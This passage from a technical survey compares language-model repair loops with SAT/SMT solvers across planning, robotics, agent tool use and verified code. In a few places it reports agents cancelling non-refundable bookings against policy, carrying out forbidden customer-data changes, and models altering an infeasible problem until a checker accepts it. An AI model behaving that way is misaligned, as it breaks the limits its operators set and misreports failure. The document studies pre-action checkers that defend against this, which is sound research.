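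The contrast with a solver is clearest in the multiple-choice questions. A program that never repeated a rejected option would answer any four-option question within four attempts. The models often went back to the same one or two options, even after being told several times that these were wrong.

The researchers then enforced part of the feedback outside the model. In each round, they generated 25 new answers, removed those that matched an earlier wrong answer and chose one of the rest at random. This improved the results, but accuracy stayed below the target. Greater randomness alone did little. The filter blocks only answers that have already failed, just as a learned clause that negates a whole assignment rules out only that assignment.

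Jiang and colleagues found no simple cause for the resistance. Models weren't more resistant when they had been more confident in their first answer, when the topic was more familiar or when the problem needed more steps, and different models got stuck on different questions. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may follow corrections more reliably. But the railway experiment shows that the difficulty remains, since more than half of GPT-6.1 Terra's first revisions didn't clearly remove the fault in the images. Some of those revisions may have failed because the model couldn't find a repair, not because it ignored the message.

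### Why the results differ

The studies look less contradictory when you compare the gain from a longer message with the result of fresh attempts. The numbers are success rates, except in the row for Sarkar.

| Study | Longer message | With bare verdict or original error | With longer message | Fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stechly and colleagues, GPT-4 | clashing nodes | about 40% | about 40% | 40% for 15 attempts |
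| Sarkar, DeepSeek | minimal core and advice | 11 of 14 solutions invented | 1 of 14 invented | not tested |
| Hall and Eiers | violated requirements and counterexample | 58.5% | 98.5% | 55.4%, almost without variation |
| Ray and Goyal, Qwen | allowed commands, in prose | 28% | 70% | not tested |
| Zhang and colleagues | descriptions of faults | 65.6% | 89.6% | not tested |
| Li and colleagues | images of the failed run | 36.1% | 39.6% | 36.5% for five attempts |

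Much of the variation comes from what the message contains. The allowed commands and the dialysis counterexamples include material that a model can copy into its next answer. A description such as "the stands face away from the chairs" also makes the repair fairly obvious. When the message is two clashing nodes or an image of a derailment, the model has to work out more of the repair itself. The same is true of most minimal cores, such as {p, q, r}. The success of alternatives and counterexamples is therefore poor evidence that minimal cores help. The direct evidence on cores is Sarkar's result, which may be due to the advice rather than the cores, and the graph-colouring result, in which cores made no difference.

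A model has more trouble turning a correct message into a correct answer when the constraints interact. Replacing one impossible command may be enough in a text game, but in a railway puzzle several cars use the same track, and a track piece that helps one car can block another. Among puzzles of medium difficulty for a search program, GPT-6.1 Terra solved 76 percent within five attempts when the cars' routes shared at most two cells, and 4 percent when they shared more than twelve. These figures measure overall success, not the gain from feedback, but they fit the finding that most local repairs moved the failure elsewhere.

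A stronger model can gain less from a message because it makes fewer of the mistakes that the message prevents, as with Gemma in Sarkar's experiment. It can also gain more because it is better at working out a repair. On a harder set of 200 railway puzzles, two models received images after each failure. The stronger one, GPT-6.1 Sol, eventually solved 58 of the 139 puzzles that it had failed at first, while Terra solved 10 of its 199. There was no comparison with fresh attempts on this set, so Sol may have succeeded because it used the images better or because it produced better new layouts.

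The choice of baseline matters most for tasks that the model sometimes solves without help. Fresh attempts then have a reasonable chance of success, so a message has to help enough to justify the extra text the model must process. Only Li and colleagues compared messages with fresh attempts using the same number of tokens, and the benefit of the messages disappeared. If the model almost never finds a correct answer by itself, more attempts are a poor substitute for the missing information. The text games seem closer to this case, although only a test with fresh attempts could confirm it.

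When a problem is infeasible, the model should report that, but it may instead change the problem until the checker accepts something. A designer can reduce this risk without relying on the checker's message by keeping the confirmed constraints where the model can't edit them. This would have prevented the false colouring of the four-node graph, provided someone had first confirmed the rule about connected nodes.

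## Language models that propose plans and actions to a checker

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known repair loop for planning, which is named after SAT Modulo Theories (SMT). A language model writes a complete plan, several external checkers called critics examine it, and a controller turns their objections into the next prompt. The researchers call the inspiration from SMT loose, and LLM-Modulo keeps the checker from DPLL(T) but little of its search.

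### Critics and controller

Hard critics test whether a plan is correct, for example whether its steps can be carried out in the given order and within the available time and resources. Planning researchers usually describe a task's possible actions, initial state and goal in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). For such tasks, the hard critic can be VAL, a program that steps through a plan and checks that each action is possible at that point and that the last one reaches the goal. Simulators and unit tests can also serve as hard critics.

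Soft critics, which may themselves be language models, judge style, a user's preferences, or whether people would understand the plan. A plan must satisfy at least all the hard critics to count as a solution, so the loop is sound if those critics are. Learned critics can't guarantee soundness. For instance, the neural network in *GNNVerifier* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2026) only estimates which steps of a plan are risky.

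A critic's message can be a bare "try again", a single fault, a list of all faults, or alternatives that a partial planner has worked out. The controller merges these messages into a consistent prompt. To make the loop more complete, it can also use prompt diversification, changing the prompt so that the next plan comes from a different part of the space of possible plans. Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge that completeness depends on the model, because the loop can't find a plan that the model never writes.

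People help write the rules once per domain and complete the task description once per problem, but they take no part in the loop between the model and the checker, because someone who keeps prompting a model until the answer looks right may supply the missing knowledge without noticing.

### Comparison with the DPLL(T) interface

| DPLL(T) | LLM-Modulo |
|---|---|
| The engine extends a partial assignment | The model writes a complete plan |
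| The theory solver checks partial assignments | The critics check complete plans |
| Every rejection comes with an explanation | The amount of detail is up to the critic |
| Theory propagation reports what already follows | Some critics suggest alternatives, but only after a failure |
| A heuristic chooses the next decision | The model chooses, and the controller can vary the prompt |
| Learned clauses permanently exclude known conflicts | No counterpart |
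| Backjumping undoes the decisions behind a conflict | No counterpart |
| The engine can prove that no solution exists | The loop stops when its budget runs out |

In the basic version that researchers tested most, each new prompt contains only the task, the latest plan and the checker's objections to it. The loop therefore drops each objection after one round, as Schöning's algorithm does. The model can rewrite some or all of the plan.

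Designers can add some of the missing parts in ordinary code. Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) tried this on travel plans in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*. If the model booked a studio with a seven-night minimum for a five-night stay, their program deleted the studio from the data in all later prompts. The deletion works like a learned clause with one literal, and the model can't overlook it because the studio is no longer in the data. Deleting unsuitable accommodation raised GPT-4o's success rate from 21.1 to 36.1 percent, but raised the smaller GPT-4o-mini's only from 12.2 to 12.7 percent.

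*GAVEL* (2026) describes a planner that makes simple repairs without the model, such as adding a step to open a closed container. The planner records the plans it has already considered so that these repairs can't loop, and it keeps the best plan so far in case later edits make things worse. But recording a plan rules out only that plan, just as a clause that negates a whole assignment rules out only that assignment.

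### Results with models from 2023 and 2024

Kambhampati and colleagues reported results for two standard kinds of planning problem. In Blocks World, a hand rearranges stacks of blocks, and in Logistics, vehicles deliver packages. With VAL as the critic and up to 15 rounds, the loop solved 82 percent of the Blocks World problems and 70 percent of the Logistics problems. GPT-4 alone solved about a third of the Blocks World problems.

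The loop solved only about 10 percent of the problems in Mystery Blocks World, which has the same rules under misleading names. In the ordinary version, an empty hand can pick up a block that is on the table with nothing on top of it. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) calls the corresponding action "attack". It requires "province" and "planet" to be true of the object and "harmony" to hold, and it makes "pain" true of the object.

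The change of names wouldn't affect a Boolean search engine, but the early language models relied heavily on what they had learned about blocks, tables and hands. Without those associations, they rarely wrote a plan that was nearly right, and a critic can only reject bad plans, not make good ones more likely. An objection that "harmony" doesn't hold is accurate, but it is unrelated to anything the model has learned.

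Travel planning is closer to the tasks people give to language models. A typical request in the TravelPlanner benchmark is for a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach for one person with $1,400. In *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework*, Gundawar, Verma and colleagues (2024) built critics that check the format, common-sense requirements such as varied restaurants, and hard constraints such as the budget. On 180 requests, with up to ten rounds each, the loop raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's success rate from 0 to 5 percent and GPT-4 Turbo's from 4.4 to 20.6 percent. With only the hard-constraint critics, GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 1.6 percent, because the loop then accepted plans that broke the other requirements.

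The later study by Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues added three tasks from the Natural Plan benchmark, again with ten rounds. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Task | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o in the loop | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | 8.3 | 23.9 | 4.4 | 25.0 |
| Trip planning | 3.4 | 40.0 | 39.4 | 47.0 |
| Meeting planning | 49.1 | 59.8 | 57.1 | 69.5 |
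| Calendar scheduling | 56.1 | 83.3 | 72.9 | 88.8 |

The gains are large, but the study didn't compare the loop with ten fresh attempts. It also took its critics from the benchmarks' own scoring code, which a real traveller wouldn't have. In meeting planning, the goal is to meet as many friends as possible, but apart from the format check, the only critic tests whether the planned meetings are feasible. It would accept a feasible schedule with fewer meetings than possible.

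### Reasoning models and the claim that language models can't plan

Kambhampati and colleagues argued that language models can neither plan nor check plans by themselves. In their tests, only about 12 percent of GPT-4's plans worked on average. They also argued on theoretical grounds that a program that spends the same time on every token can't be reasoning in a principled way. A few months later, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

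*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) found that o1-preview solved 97.8 percent of Blocks World problems with three to five blocks and 52.8 percent of the Mystery versions. On larger problems that needed at least 20 steps, it solved only about 24 percent. The researchers then put o1-preview in a loop with a sound checker.

The last column of the table below shows the largest share of problems that independent attempts could have solved, which is 1 − (1 − p)^n for n attempts with an average success rate of p. The share is lower if some problems are harder than others.

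| Task | o1-preview alone | With checker | Rounds | Upper limit for independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks World, 20 or more steps | 23.6% | 98.2% | 7 | 85% |
| Sokoban | 12.7% | 43.6% | 7 | 61% |
| Graph colouring, 20 nodes | 64% | 94% | 10 | over 99% |
| TravelPlanner | 10% | 65% | 10 | 65% |
| Trip planning, 10 cities | 4% | 15.5% | 4 | 15% |

Only the Blocks World result is clearly above the limit, so the messages or the record of earlier attempts probably helped there. Repeated guessing could explain the whole gain in the other rows, although it would probably have solved fewer problems than the limit. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026), a more recent paper, also tested independent restarts. It reports that a verifier's feedback beat them by about 14 percentage points on random grids, but that restarts achieved most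 of the gain on more regular families of problems.

By 2026 the best models could match specialised planners even without a repair loop. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) created 360 new tasks in eight domains, including Blocks World tasks with up to 477 blocks. VAL checked the finished plans, but the models received no feedback. The best classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, had 30 minutes per task.

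| System | Ordinary names (of 360) | Random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Gemini's reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the domains, such as Sokoban, from their structure despite the random names, which may have helped it there. But in the four domains it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer tasks in total than with the ordinary names, so it can plan with unfamiliar symbols.

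The claim that language models can't plan is therefore out of date, at least for finding any valid plan in a fully described task. The argument about time per token also matters less once a model can write tens of thousands of tokens before it answers. Models' ability still varies across kinds of task. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 of 45 planetary rover tasks, while LAMA, another classical planner, solved 34. Corrêa and colleagues also note that classical planners are still far ahead at finding the shortest plan.

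Scores for current models vary a lot with the test. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash alone solved 97 percent of Mystery Blocks World problems, while GPT-5.4 alone solved only 33 percent. GPT-5.4 reached 100 percent when it wrote the PDDL description and a planner did the search, but Gemini gained almost nothing from this setup. On Natural Plan, the planner and validator made little difference to either model's score.

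Another language model graded these answers against a reference plan, so it may have marked some valid plans wrong. In trip planning, Gemini scored 98 percent and GPT-5.4 scored 5 percent. In the reference answers, a travel day counts as a day in both cities. La Malfa and colleagues observed other GPT-5 models counting it only in the city of departure, so low scores on this task partly reflect a different convention for counting days. A critic's message can reveal the convention, which may also explain some of GPT-4o's improvement from 3.4 to 40 percent in the earlier study.

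The newer models still lack the solver's guarantee. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview 100 impossible Blocks World problems, it identified 27 as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54. OpenAI's later o3 model recognised every impossible task in *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents* (2025), although it solved only 60 to 80 percent of the solvable ones. Even a perfect record on a test doesn't prove that the next task a model calls impossible is actually impossible. A checker remains useful for rejecting failed plans, but a better model's plans need fewer repairs.

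### Why not use a classical planner?

If a task already has a formal description, a classical planner could solve it directly. Kambhampati and colleagues raise this objection and concede that a planner can be orders of magnitude more efficient where it applies. The planner Fast Downward solved all the smaller Blocks World problems in the o1 study, averaging 0.12 seconds each on a personal computer. On the same problems, o1-preview took 40 seconds each, cost about $42 per 100 problems and made mistakes.

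They reply that a planner restricts what a task may contain, because someone has to express the whole task in the planner's language, whereas LLM-Modulo only needs critics that can object to a finished plan. They compare this to mission planning at NASA, where people and programs each examine a plan from their own perspective and at best certify that they have no objection. Nobody has to combine all these perspectives into one formal model that a planner could search.

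The reply is convincing for such tasks, but not for Blocks World or Logistics. VAL needs the same PDDL description as a planner, so anyone who can run this critic can also run a planner. The loop has the advantage over a planner when it is much easier to check a plan than to describe everything needed to find one, for example when the critics are a simulator, a budget calculation and a person's preferences.

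Results on large problems have since weakened the objection. *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) compares GPT-5.2 with two planners on 48 Blocks World problems chosen to be very complex, with a limit of 300 seconds per problem. GPT-5.2 solved all 48 in about 102 seconds on average, whereas Fast Downward solved 13. One likely reason is that Blocks World has an easy general strategy, which is to put all the blocks on the table and then build the required stacks. Corrêa and colleagues often saw Gemini use it. A general-purpose planner has to search for a solution without this shortcut. These comparisons measure time and solved problems, not computing resources, and a planner running on one processor core still uses far less energy than a large language model.

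### Robots and motion-planning failures

In TAMPEST, an SMT solver received the motion planner's failures as constraints. In *LLM3* (2024), a language model replaces the solver and chooses both the actions and numerical details such as positions. Its prompt, reproduced in *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability* (2025), lists the earlier plans and their motion failures. The model may choose new numbers for the failed action or reverse earlier actions that had succeeded. It therefore has to decide how far to go back, whereas a solver derives this from the conflict.

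Siburian, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Grounded Vision-Language Interpreter for Long-Horizon Bimanual Task and Motion Planning*, gave the model a different role, which is to write the PDDL problem. Their two-armed robot performs kitchen tasks such as slicing a cucumber. A vision-language model writes the problem from a photograph and an instruction, Fast Downward finds the sequence of actions, and a motion planner searches for collision-free movements.

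In one failed plan, the robot's arm b held the cucumber on the cutting board while arm a was supposed to take the knife from its holder. The motion planner found that the arms would collide. The language model received the planner's technical comments, the list of actions with the failed one marked, and a sentence describing the collision. The model can respond by adding a fact to the PDDL problem, such as "arm a cannot reach the knife in the holder", and Fast Downward then searches again.

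The added fact constrains the search like a learned clause, because Fast Downward always applies it. But it may exclude too much. The collision happened while arm b was holding the cucumber, and the fact doesn't include arm b, so it would also rule out a plan in which arm a takes the knife first. A correct explanation would have included arm b's position.

Siburian and colleagues report a mean success rate 17.5 percent higher than that of a model that writes the plan directly, and a further gain of 32.9 percent from correcting failed plans. The second figure compares correction with no correction, so it includes the benefit of simply trying again. Because a second random search may find a path that the first one missed, the system in *Kinodynamic Task and Motion Planning using VLM-guided and Interleaved Sampling* (2025) repeats a failed step with new random samples before it queries the model.

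### Actions that can't be undone

All these loops can safely discard a rejected plan because none of it has been executed. A software agent that books flights or issues refunds often acts step by step, and each step changes the world. In DPLL(T) terms, an irreversible action, once executed, becomes a literal fixed before the first decision. If it later conflicts with the goal, there is no decision to backjump over. The original task may have had a solution, but the agent can no longer reach it, even with a systematic search.

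In Sokoban, the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box in a corner stays there for good. A wrong move in Blocks World only wastes time, because the hand can always take a stack apart again.

An agent's tools often do not block actions that violate policy. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes agents that cancel non-refundable reservations against company policy. The cancellation succeeds because the booking tool accepts any correctly formatted request, and the policy exists only as text in the agent's instructions. The agent receives no error message, so a loop that reacts to errors would never start.

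A checker can prevent this if it examines each action before the tool carries it out. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) writes the checker's rules in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Some rules permit a class of actions, some add requirements and some forbid actions outright. The checker blocks an action if no rule permits it, if a requirement isn't met, or if information that a rule needs is missing. Rules can refer to the past, for example by requiring that the agent looked up a booking before changing it. *LEANGUARD* also proves that the checker allows an action only if the formal policy does.

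They tested five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters on simulated customer service for shops, airlines and telephone companies. Without the checker, the agents carried out at least 33 forbidden actions that changed a customer's data, and with it they carried out none. In one version, the agent learned only that its action had not gone through, while in the other it also received the violated rule and a hint such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange".

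The longer message helped agents stop repeating themselves, reducing blocked attempts from 983 to 719. Agents later met the missing requirement and correctly carried out 48 of the blocked actions, up from 34. This low number isn't necessarily a failure, because many blocked actions should never happen at all. The share of completed tasks rose only from 68.9 to 70.9 percent, which could be chance, and it was 72.7 percent without any checker.

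Unlike conflicts in a solver, these denials can be temporary. If a set of literals is inconsistent, adding more literals can't make it consistent, so the solver can store the conflict permanently. But an exchange that the checker blocks for lack of confirmation becomes legal once the customer agrees. A program that stores these denials has to include the missing condition, because storing only "never make this exchange" would block the correct solution.

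Sankar and colleagues also used Lean to search for a similar action that the policy allows. The search found a permitted alternative, typically within two milliseconds, for 88 of the 252 denials caused by a wrong value, such as a refund to the wrong payment method. The agents never received these alternatives, because the search ran after the experiment.

A checker that checks one action at a time can still approve a series of actions that leaves an agent unable to finish its task. For example, each purchase may be within the budget, until too little money remains for the flight home. *Soteria* (2026) describes a system that checks the whole plan before the agent acts. It tries to prove that every tool call will be valid, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every possible execution complies with the policy. The proof relies on a description of what each tool does, so the plan can still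 fail if a tool behaves differently.

*Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents complete a task without making an invalid call. When GPT-5.4 followed its own unchecked plan on a benchmark of multi-step requests, it reached the goal in 94 percent of runs, but only 47 percent of runs were free of invalid calls, so at least 47 percent succeeded after making one. Checking and revising the plan beforehand raised the share of runs without invalid calls to 94 percent. The plan checker was also a language model, so it could not guarantee that an approved plan was free of invalid calls. The benchmark also rejected invalid calls and let the agent continue, so errors did less harm than they would with a booking tool that carries out a mistaken cancellation.

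Checking a plan in advance can't prevent every physical failure. A robot may drop an object where its arm can't reach, and then no new plan will help. The robot in *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (2026) calls a remote operator in such cases. The operator controls the robot directly to fix the problem, then describes the result in words so that the language model can continue planning from the new situation.

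## Language models that write code for a verifier

A program has to work for every input it may receive, while a plan only has to work from one starting state. Nobody can try all the inputs, so programmers combine compilers, test suites, program verifiers and proof checkers. These checkers differ greatly in how precisely they can explain a rejection.

### What each checker returns

A compiler checks whether a program follows the rules of its language before anyone runs it. A typical error message gives a line and two things that conflict, such as a function that takes a number and an argument that is text. This pair is close to a minimal core, since changing either one could remove the conflict. Compiler messages can also mislead, and *Can LLMs Reason Like Automated Theorem Provers for Rust Verification?* (2026) gives the example of an expression with several type conversions. The paper's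 repair prompt tells the model to put each conversion in parentheses.

A test suite runs the program on chosen inputs. If the program crashes, the error report gives the line where it stopped, which is usually near the fault. If the program finishes with a wrong result, the test reports an assertion failure, with the input, the expected result and the actual result. The line number in this report refers to the test, so it doesn't help locate the fault in the program. If the test is hidden, the report shows only that something failed.

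Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, compare the information in a pass-or-fail verdict with that in an execution trace. Finding a fault that is equally likely to be in any of 32 lines takes five bits, and a verdict carries at most one. A trace, which records the values of the variables line by line, carries at least as much information as the verdict, although a model may not be able to use it.

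The failures with the least informative messages are also the hardest to repair. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) tested seven models from 2024 and 2025. The models repaired about 77 percent of errors caused by undefined names but only about 45 percent of assertion failures. In Adnan and Kuhn's experiments on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, 79 percent of the failures that remained after five repair attempts were assertion failures.

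A program verifier tries to prove that a program is correct for every input. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus verifies Rust programs. The programmer states what must be true before and after each function runs, and adds annotations that help with the proof. The verifier turns the program and these statements into separate proof obligations and passes them to an SMT solver. *VeruSteer* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a Verus message gives the kind of failure, its location and the expression concerned. An obligation can go unproved even if the program is correct, because the program may lack an annotation that the proof needs.

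The SMT solver inside the verifier can't supply a minimal core for a rejection, because an "unsatisfiable" answer leads to rejection in DPLL(T) but to acceptance in the verifier. To prove an obligation, the verifier sends the solver a formula describing a state in which the assumptions hold and the conclusion fails. If no such state exists, the obligation holds, and a core would list the assumptions that the proof needed. If the proof fails, the solver returns a counterexample or "unknown" instead of a core.

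In the proof language Lean, the model has to write the proof itself. When a step fails, Lean returns the error, its location and the goal state, which lists the facts available at that point and the statement still to prove. The repair loop in *LLM2Cert* (2026) sends these to the model with its previous proof, for up to six ordinary rounds. The goal state shows exactly what remains to be proved, but not whether it can be proved, and an earlier step may have made that impossible.

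The verifier in *CIR+CVN* (2026) is designed to support repair. It looks for faults such as deadlocks, where parts of a program wait for each other forever. It returns the sequence of statements that leads to the fault, a summary of which part holds or waits for which resource, and the small section of code involved. It also lists what the repair must preserve. A DPLL(T) explanation doesn't need such a list, because the Boolean search can't alter the original clauses.

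### One loop invariant from error to repair

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ExVerus*, give an example of a wrong loop invariant. In simplified form, the loop adds up a list `a` of N ones, where N is greater than zero:

```
i = 0
while i < N:
    if i == 0: sum = 0
    else:      sum = sum + a[i]
    i = i + 1
```

The program must guarantee that `sum` is at most N at the end. An invariant that proves this must be true before the first pass, stay true after each pass, and imply the guarantee when the loop ends. The model proposed `sum ≤ i`. The repair then went as follows.

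1. Verus rejected the invariant with the message that it was "not satisfied before loop".
2. ExVerus produced a counterexample with N = 2, i = 0 and `sum` = 1. The variable `sum` still contains whatever value it had before the loop, and that value can be greater than zero.
3. ExVerus copied the body of the loop into a separate function, inserted these values and ran Verus on it. The invariant failed as expected, so the counterexample was genuine.
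4. A language model judged that the program could really reach this state. The invariant was therefore false and needed replacing, not just support from further annotations.
5. The model changed the invariant to "if i > 0, then `sum ≤ i`", and Verus accepted the program.

The new invariant imposes no condition before the first pass, when i is 0. That pass sets `sum` to 0 and i to 1, and every later pass adds 1 to both. At the end i equals N, and since N is greater than zero, `sum` is at most N. Deleting the invariant would also have removed the original error, but then the verifier could not have proved the final guarantee.

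An earlier system, AutoVerus, has handwritten repair instructions for each type of error. It spent 16 attempts on this message without success.

Readable counterexamples are hard to get from the queries that Verus produces. For a function that finds the largest number in a list, the query was 7,083 lines long. Z3 returned "unknown" and a 3,130-line log, in which the list had a length of 1,681 and most of its entries were unspecified. ExVerus instead has a language model write a much smaller query about the variables in the source code, for instance with a list of only two entries. Because the language model can make mistakes, ExVerus checks counterexamples to invariants as in step 3.

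The table shows the percentage of 146 Verus tasks that five models solved, with a limit of ten repair rounds.

| Method | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | Qwen3-Coder | o4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verus error message | 60.3 | 43.2 | 69.2 | 69.2 | 83.6 |
| counterexamples and general repair advice | 64.4 | 46.6 | 65.8 | 68.5 | 84.9 |
| complete ExVerus | 71.9 | 51.4 | 71.9 | 74.7 | 88.4 |

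Adding counterexamples to the prompt raised the average by about one percentage point. The complete system gained more than five further points. It validates the counterexamples, writes five candidate repairs per round and, for invariants, ranks them by how many counterexamples they block. Some of the further gain may come simply from writing more candidates.

The ranking does seem useful, though. One test used 187 proofs, each with one wrong invariant, and a single counterexample per proof. Verus accepted 71 percent of the candidates that blocked the counterexample and 25 percent of those that didn't. Counterexamples may therefore be more useful as a filter outside the model than as text in its prompt.

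### Success rates in Dafny, Verus and Lean

In the easier benchmarks, the model only has to add annotations to an existing program. DafnyBench has 782 such tasks. *DafnyPro* (2026) reports a success rate of 86.2 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet within ten attempts, after repairing 70 benchmark programs that didn't compile. In *AxDafny*, Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) reached 92.7 percent with a loop that writes and repairs annotations in response to the verifier.

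Models can also handle much longer programs. Yang and colleagues cite a result in which a general-purpose coding agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 81 percent of more than 800 proof tasks from real Verus projects. The tasks averaged 947 lines.

Scores are lower when the model must write both the program and its proof. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) specifies 77 textbook algorithms identically in Dafny, Verus and Lean. The table gives the percentage that the verifier accepted and a language model also judged to implement the requested algorithm.

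| Model | Repair rounds | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 8 | 42.9 | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15 | 40.3 | 24.7 | 7.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 | 30.5 | 6.5 | 5.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15 | 13.5 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

Stronger models have appeared since, so these numbers probably understate what is now possible. The differences between the languages are more informative, because they show that a precise message about a failed proof can't help a model until it can write code the verifier can process. In Dafny, Gemini corrected most of its syntax and type errors within a few rounds and could then work on the proof. In Verus, such errors persisted through all 15 rounds, because the code has to satisfy both Rust's strict syntax and the verifier's own rules. In Lean, the model often cited theorems that don't exist.

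Gemini's acceptance rate in Dafny nearly tripled over the 15 rounds, while GPT-OSS-120B had almost stopped improving by the third. Neither result shows how much of the improvement came from the messages and how much from the additional attempts.

### Repair compared with fresh attempts

In 2023 Theo Olausson and colleagues studied self-repair in code generation, where a model corrects its own program. According to Arimbur's summary, GPT-4 benefited substantially, but weaker models such as GPT-3.5 often failed to improve or got worse. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, notes that Olausson and colleagues also found that repair was often no better than drawing more independent samples.

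Repair now also helps smaller models, at least compared with a single attempt. Arimbur allowed up to five attempts on two sets of fairly easy programming tasks. All seven models improved, by 5 to 17 percentage points on one set and 16 to 30 on the other. The smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, gained 10 and 16 points. The first two repair rounds produced at least three-quarters of the gains.

Verma compared repairing a failed program with writing a new one on 378 short programming tasks, using Qwen2.5-Coder models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. If a model's first program failed, it had up to eight more attempts. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

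| Added to the task in each new attempt | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| failed program and test output | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 |
| the same, with an instruction to diagnose the fault first | 68.8 | 74.3 | 82.8 |

The choice of baseline reverses the conclusion for the smallest model. With test output, its success rate was 12.2 points higher than with a single attempt but 6.1 points lower than with fresh attempts. Verma also found no improvement from test output over the bare notice that could be distinguished from chance.

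Verma attributes the harm to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an earlier answer. When the prompt contained the failed program, 33 to 68 percent of new programs were nearly identical to the previous one, compared with 2 to 14 percent for fresh attempts. Adding solutions to other tasks had no measurable effect, so longer prompts alone don't explain the harm. The harm was smaller for models whose first programs were better, and at 7 billion parameters no method was clearly best.

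With larger models and harder tasks, feedback can solve more tasks than fresh attempts. Adnan and Kuhn tested four Qwen2.5 models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on the tasks each had failed to solve after five repairs. They compared six fresh attempts with a new repair loop of the same length, in which the model received its program with the variables' values written beside each line. On BigCodeBench, the loop with traces solved 299 of the 1,014 failed cases, and fresh attempts solved 227. The loop's lead grew from 9 of 320 cases for the smallest model to 24 of 214 for the largest. They ran each configuration only once.

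This result fits Verma's. A small model's fresh attempts vary a lot, so keeping a bad first program gives up the chance of a better one. Adnan and Kuhn suggest that a more capable model tends to write the same wrong program again, so it needs new information to write a different one. Traces provided such information and reduced the share of repairs that returned exactly the same code from 28 to 8 percent. Repair solved 261 cases with the traces of all failing tests, fewer than with only the first failing test's trace.

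Traces didn't help on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems. Fresh attempts solved 29 of 449 failed cases and the loop with traces solved 22, a difference that could be due to chance. Some tests were hidden, but traces brought no clear gain on the visible ones either. Adnan and Kuhn attribute this to models often choosing the wrong algorithm for such problems, in which case the trace accurately records a program built on the wrong idea.

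Zhao and colleagues compared repair with independent sampling for verified code, using the same total number of generated programs, but only for GPT-OSS-120B. Repair was no better than independent samples in any of the three languages, and long repair chains were often worse. Models have become much better at repair since 2023, but its advantage over fresh attempts still depends on the model and the type of fault.

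### Exact feedback with a small effect on correct answers

*ORSMT* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the accuracy of a checker's feedback separately from its effect on repair. The test problems are optimization problems in ordinary language, such as how many boats, planes, trains and trucks to make from limited wood and steel. A language model writes each problem first as mathematics and then as a program. The ORSMT system translates both into exact formulas, and an SMT solver looks for a decision that one version allows and the other forbids. The system links any such counterexample to the constraints involved.

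In one case, the mathematics required at least as many planes as boats, but the program required at least as many boats as planes. The best solution was to make 89 trains and nothing else, so both versions gave the correct answer, 623. ReLoop, a checker that runs the program, accepted it. ORSMT found that making a single plane would satisfy the mathematics but not the program.

Six Qwen2.5 models each attempted 3,034 problems. ORSMT found that the mathematics and the program matched in 7,867 attempts and didn't match in 1,905. It had no verdict on the other 8,432, mostly because one of the two was missing or unusable. Running the programs with ReLoop exposed only 181 of the 1,905 mismatches. Opt-Verifier, which uses a language model to judge, flagged 1,656 of the mismatches but also 4,576 of the matching pairs. Some of those 4,576 objections may have been justified, because the mathematics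 and the program can match and still misstate the original problem.

The effect on repair is harder to isolate. After one revision by Qwen2.5-14B, ORSMT restored a match in 84.4 percent of the 1,905 cases, compared with 5.7 percent for ReLoop and 3.6 percent for Opt-Verifier. But ORSMT also rebuilt one version mechanically from the other after the revision, and that step made all 1,905 pairs match even without a language model. The 84.4 percent is therefore not evidence that the model could use the feedback.

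The share of outputs that matched and gave the correct answer is a better measure. It was 44.8 percent with ReLoop, 49.4 percent with Opt-Verifier and 50.9 percent with ORSMT when it chose among five candidates. The lead over Opt-Verifier could be due to chance. With a single candidate, ORSMT scored between 46.4 and 49.6 percent, depending on how it reviewed the revision. Exact feedback produced few additional correct answers. One likely reason is that a counterexample shows where the two versions differ, but not which one fits the original text.

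### A DPLL(T) solver written by a coding agent

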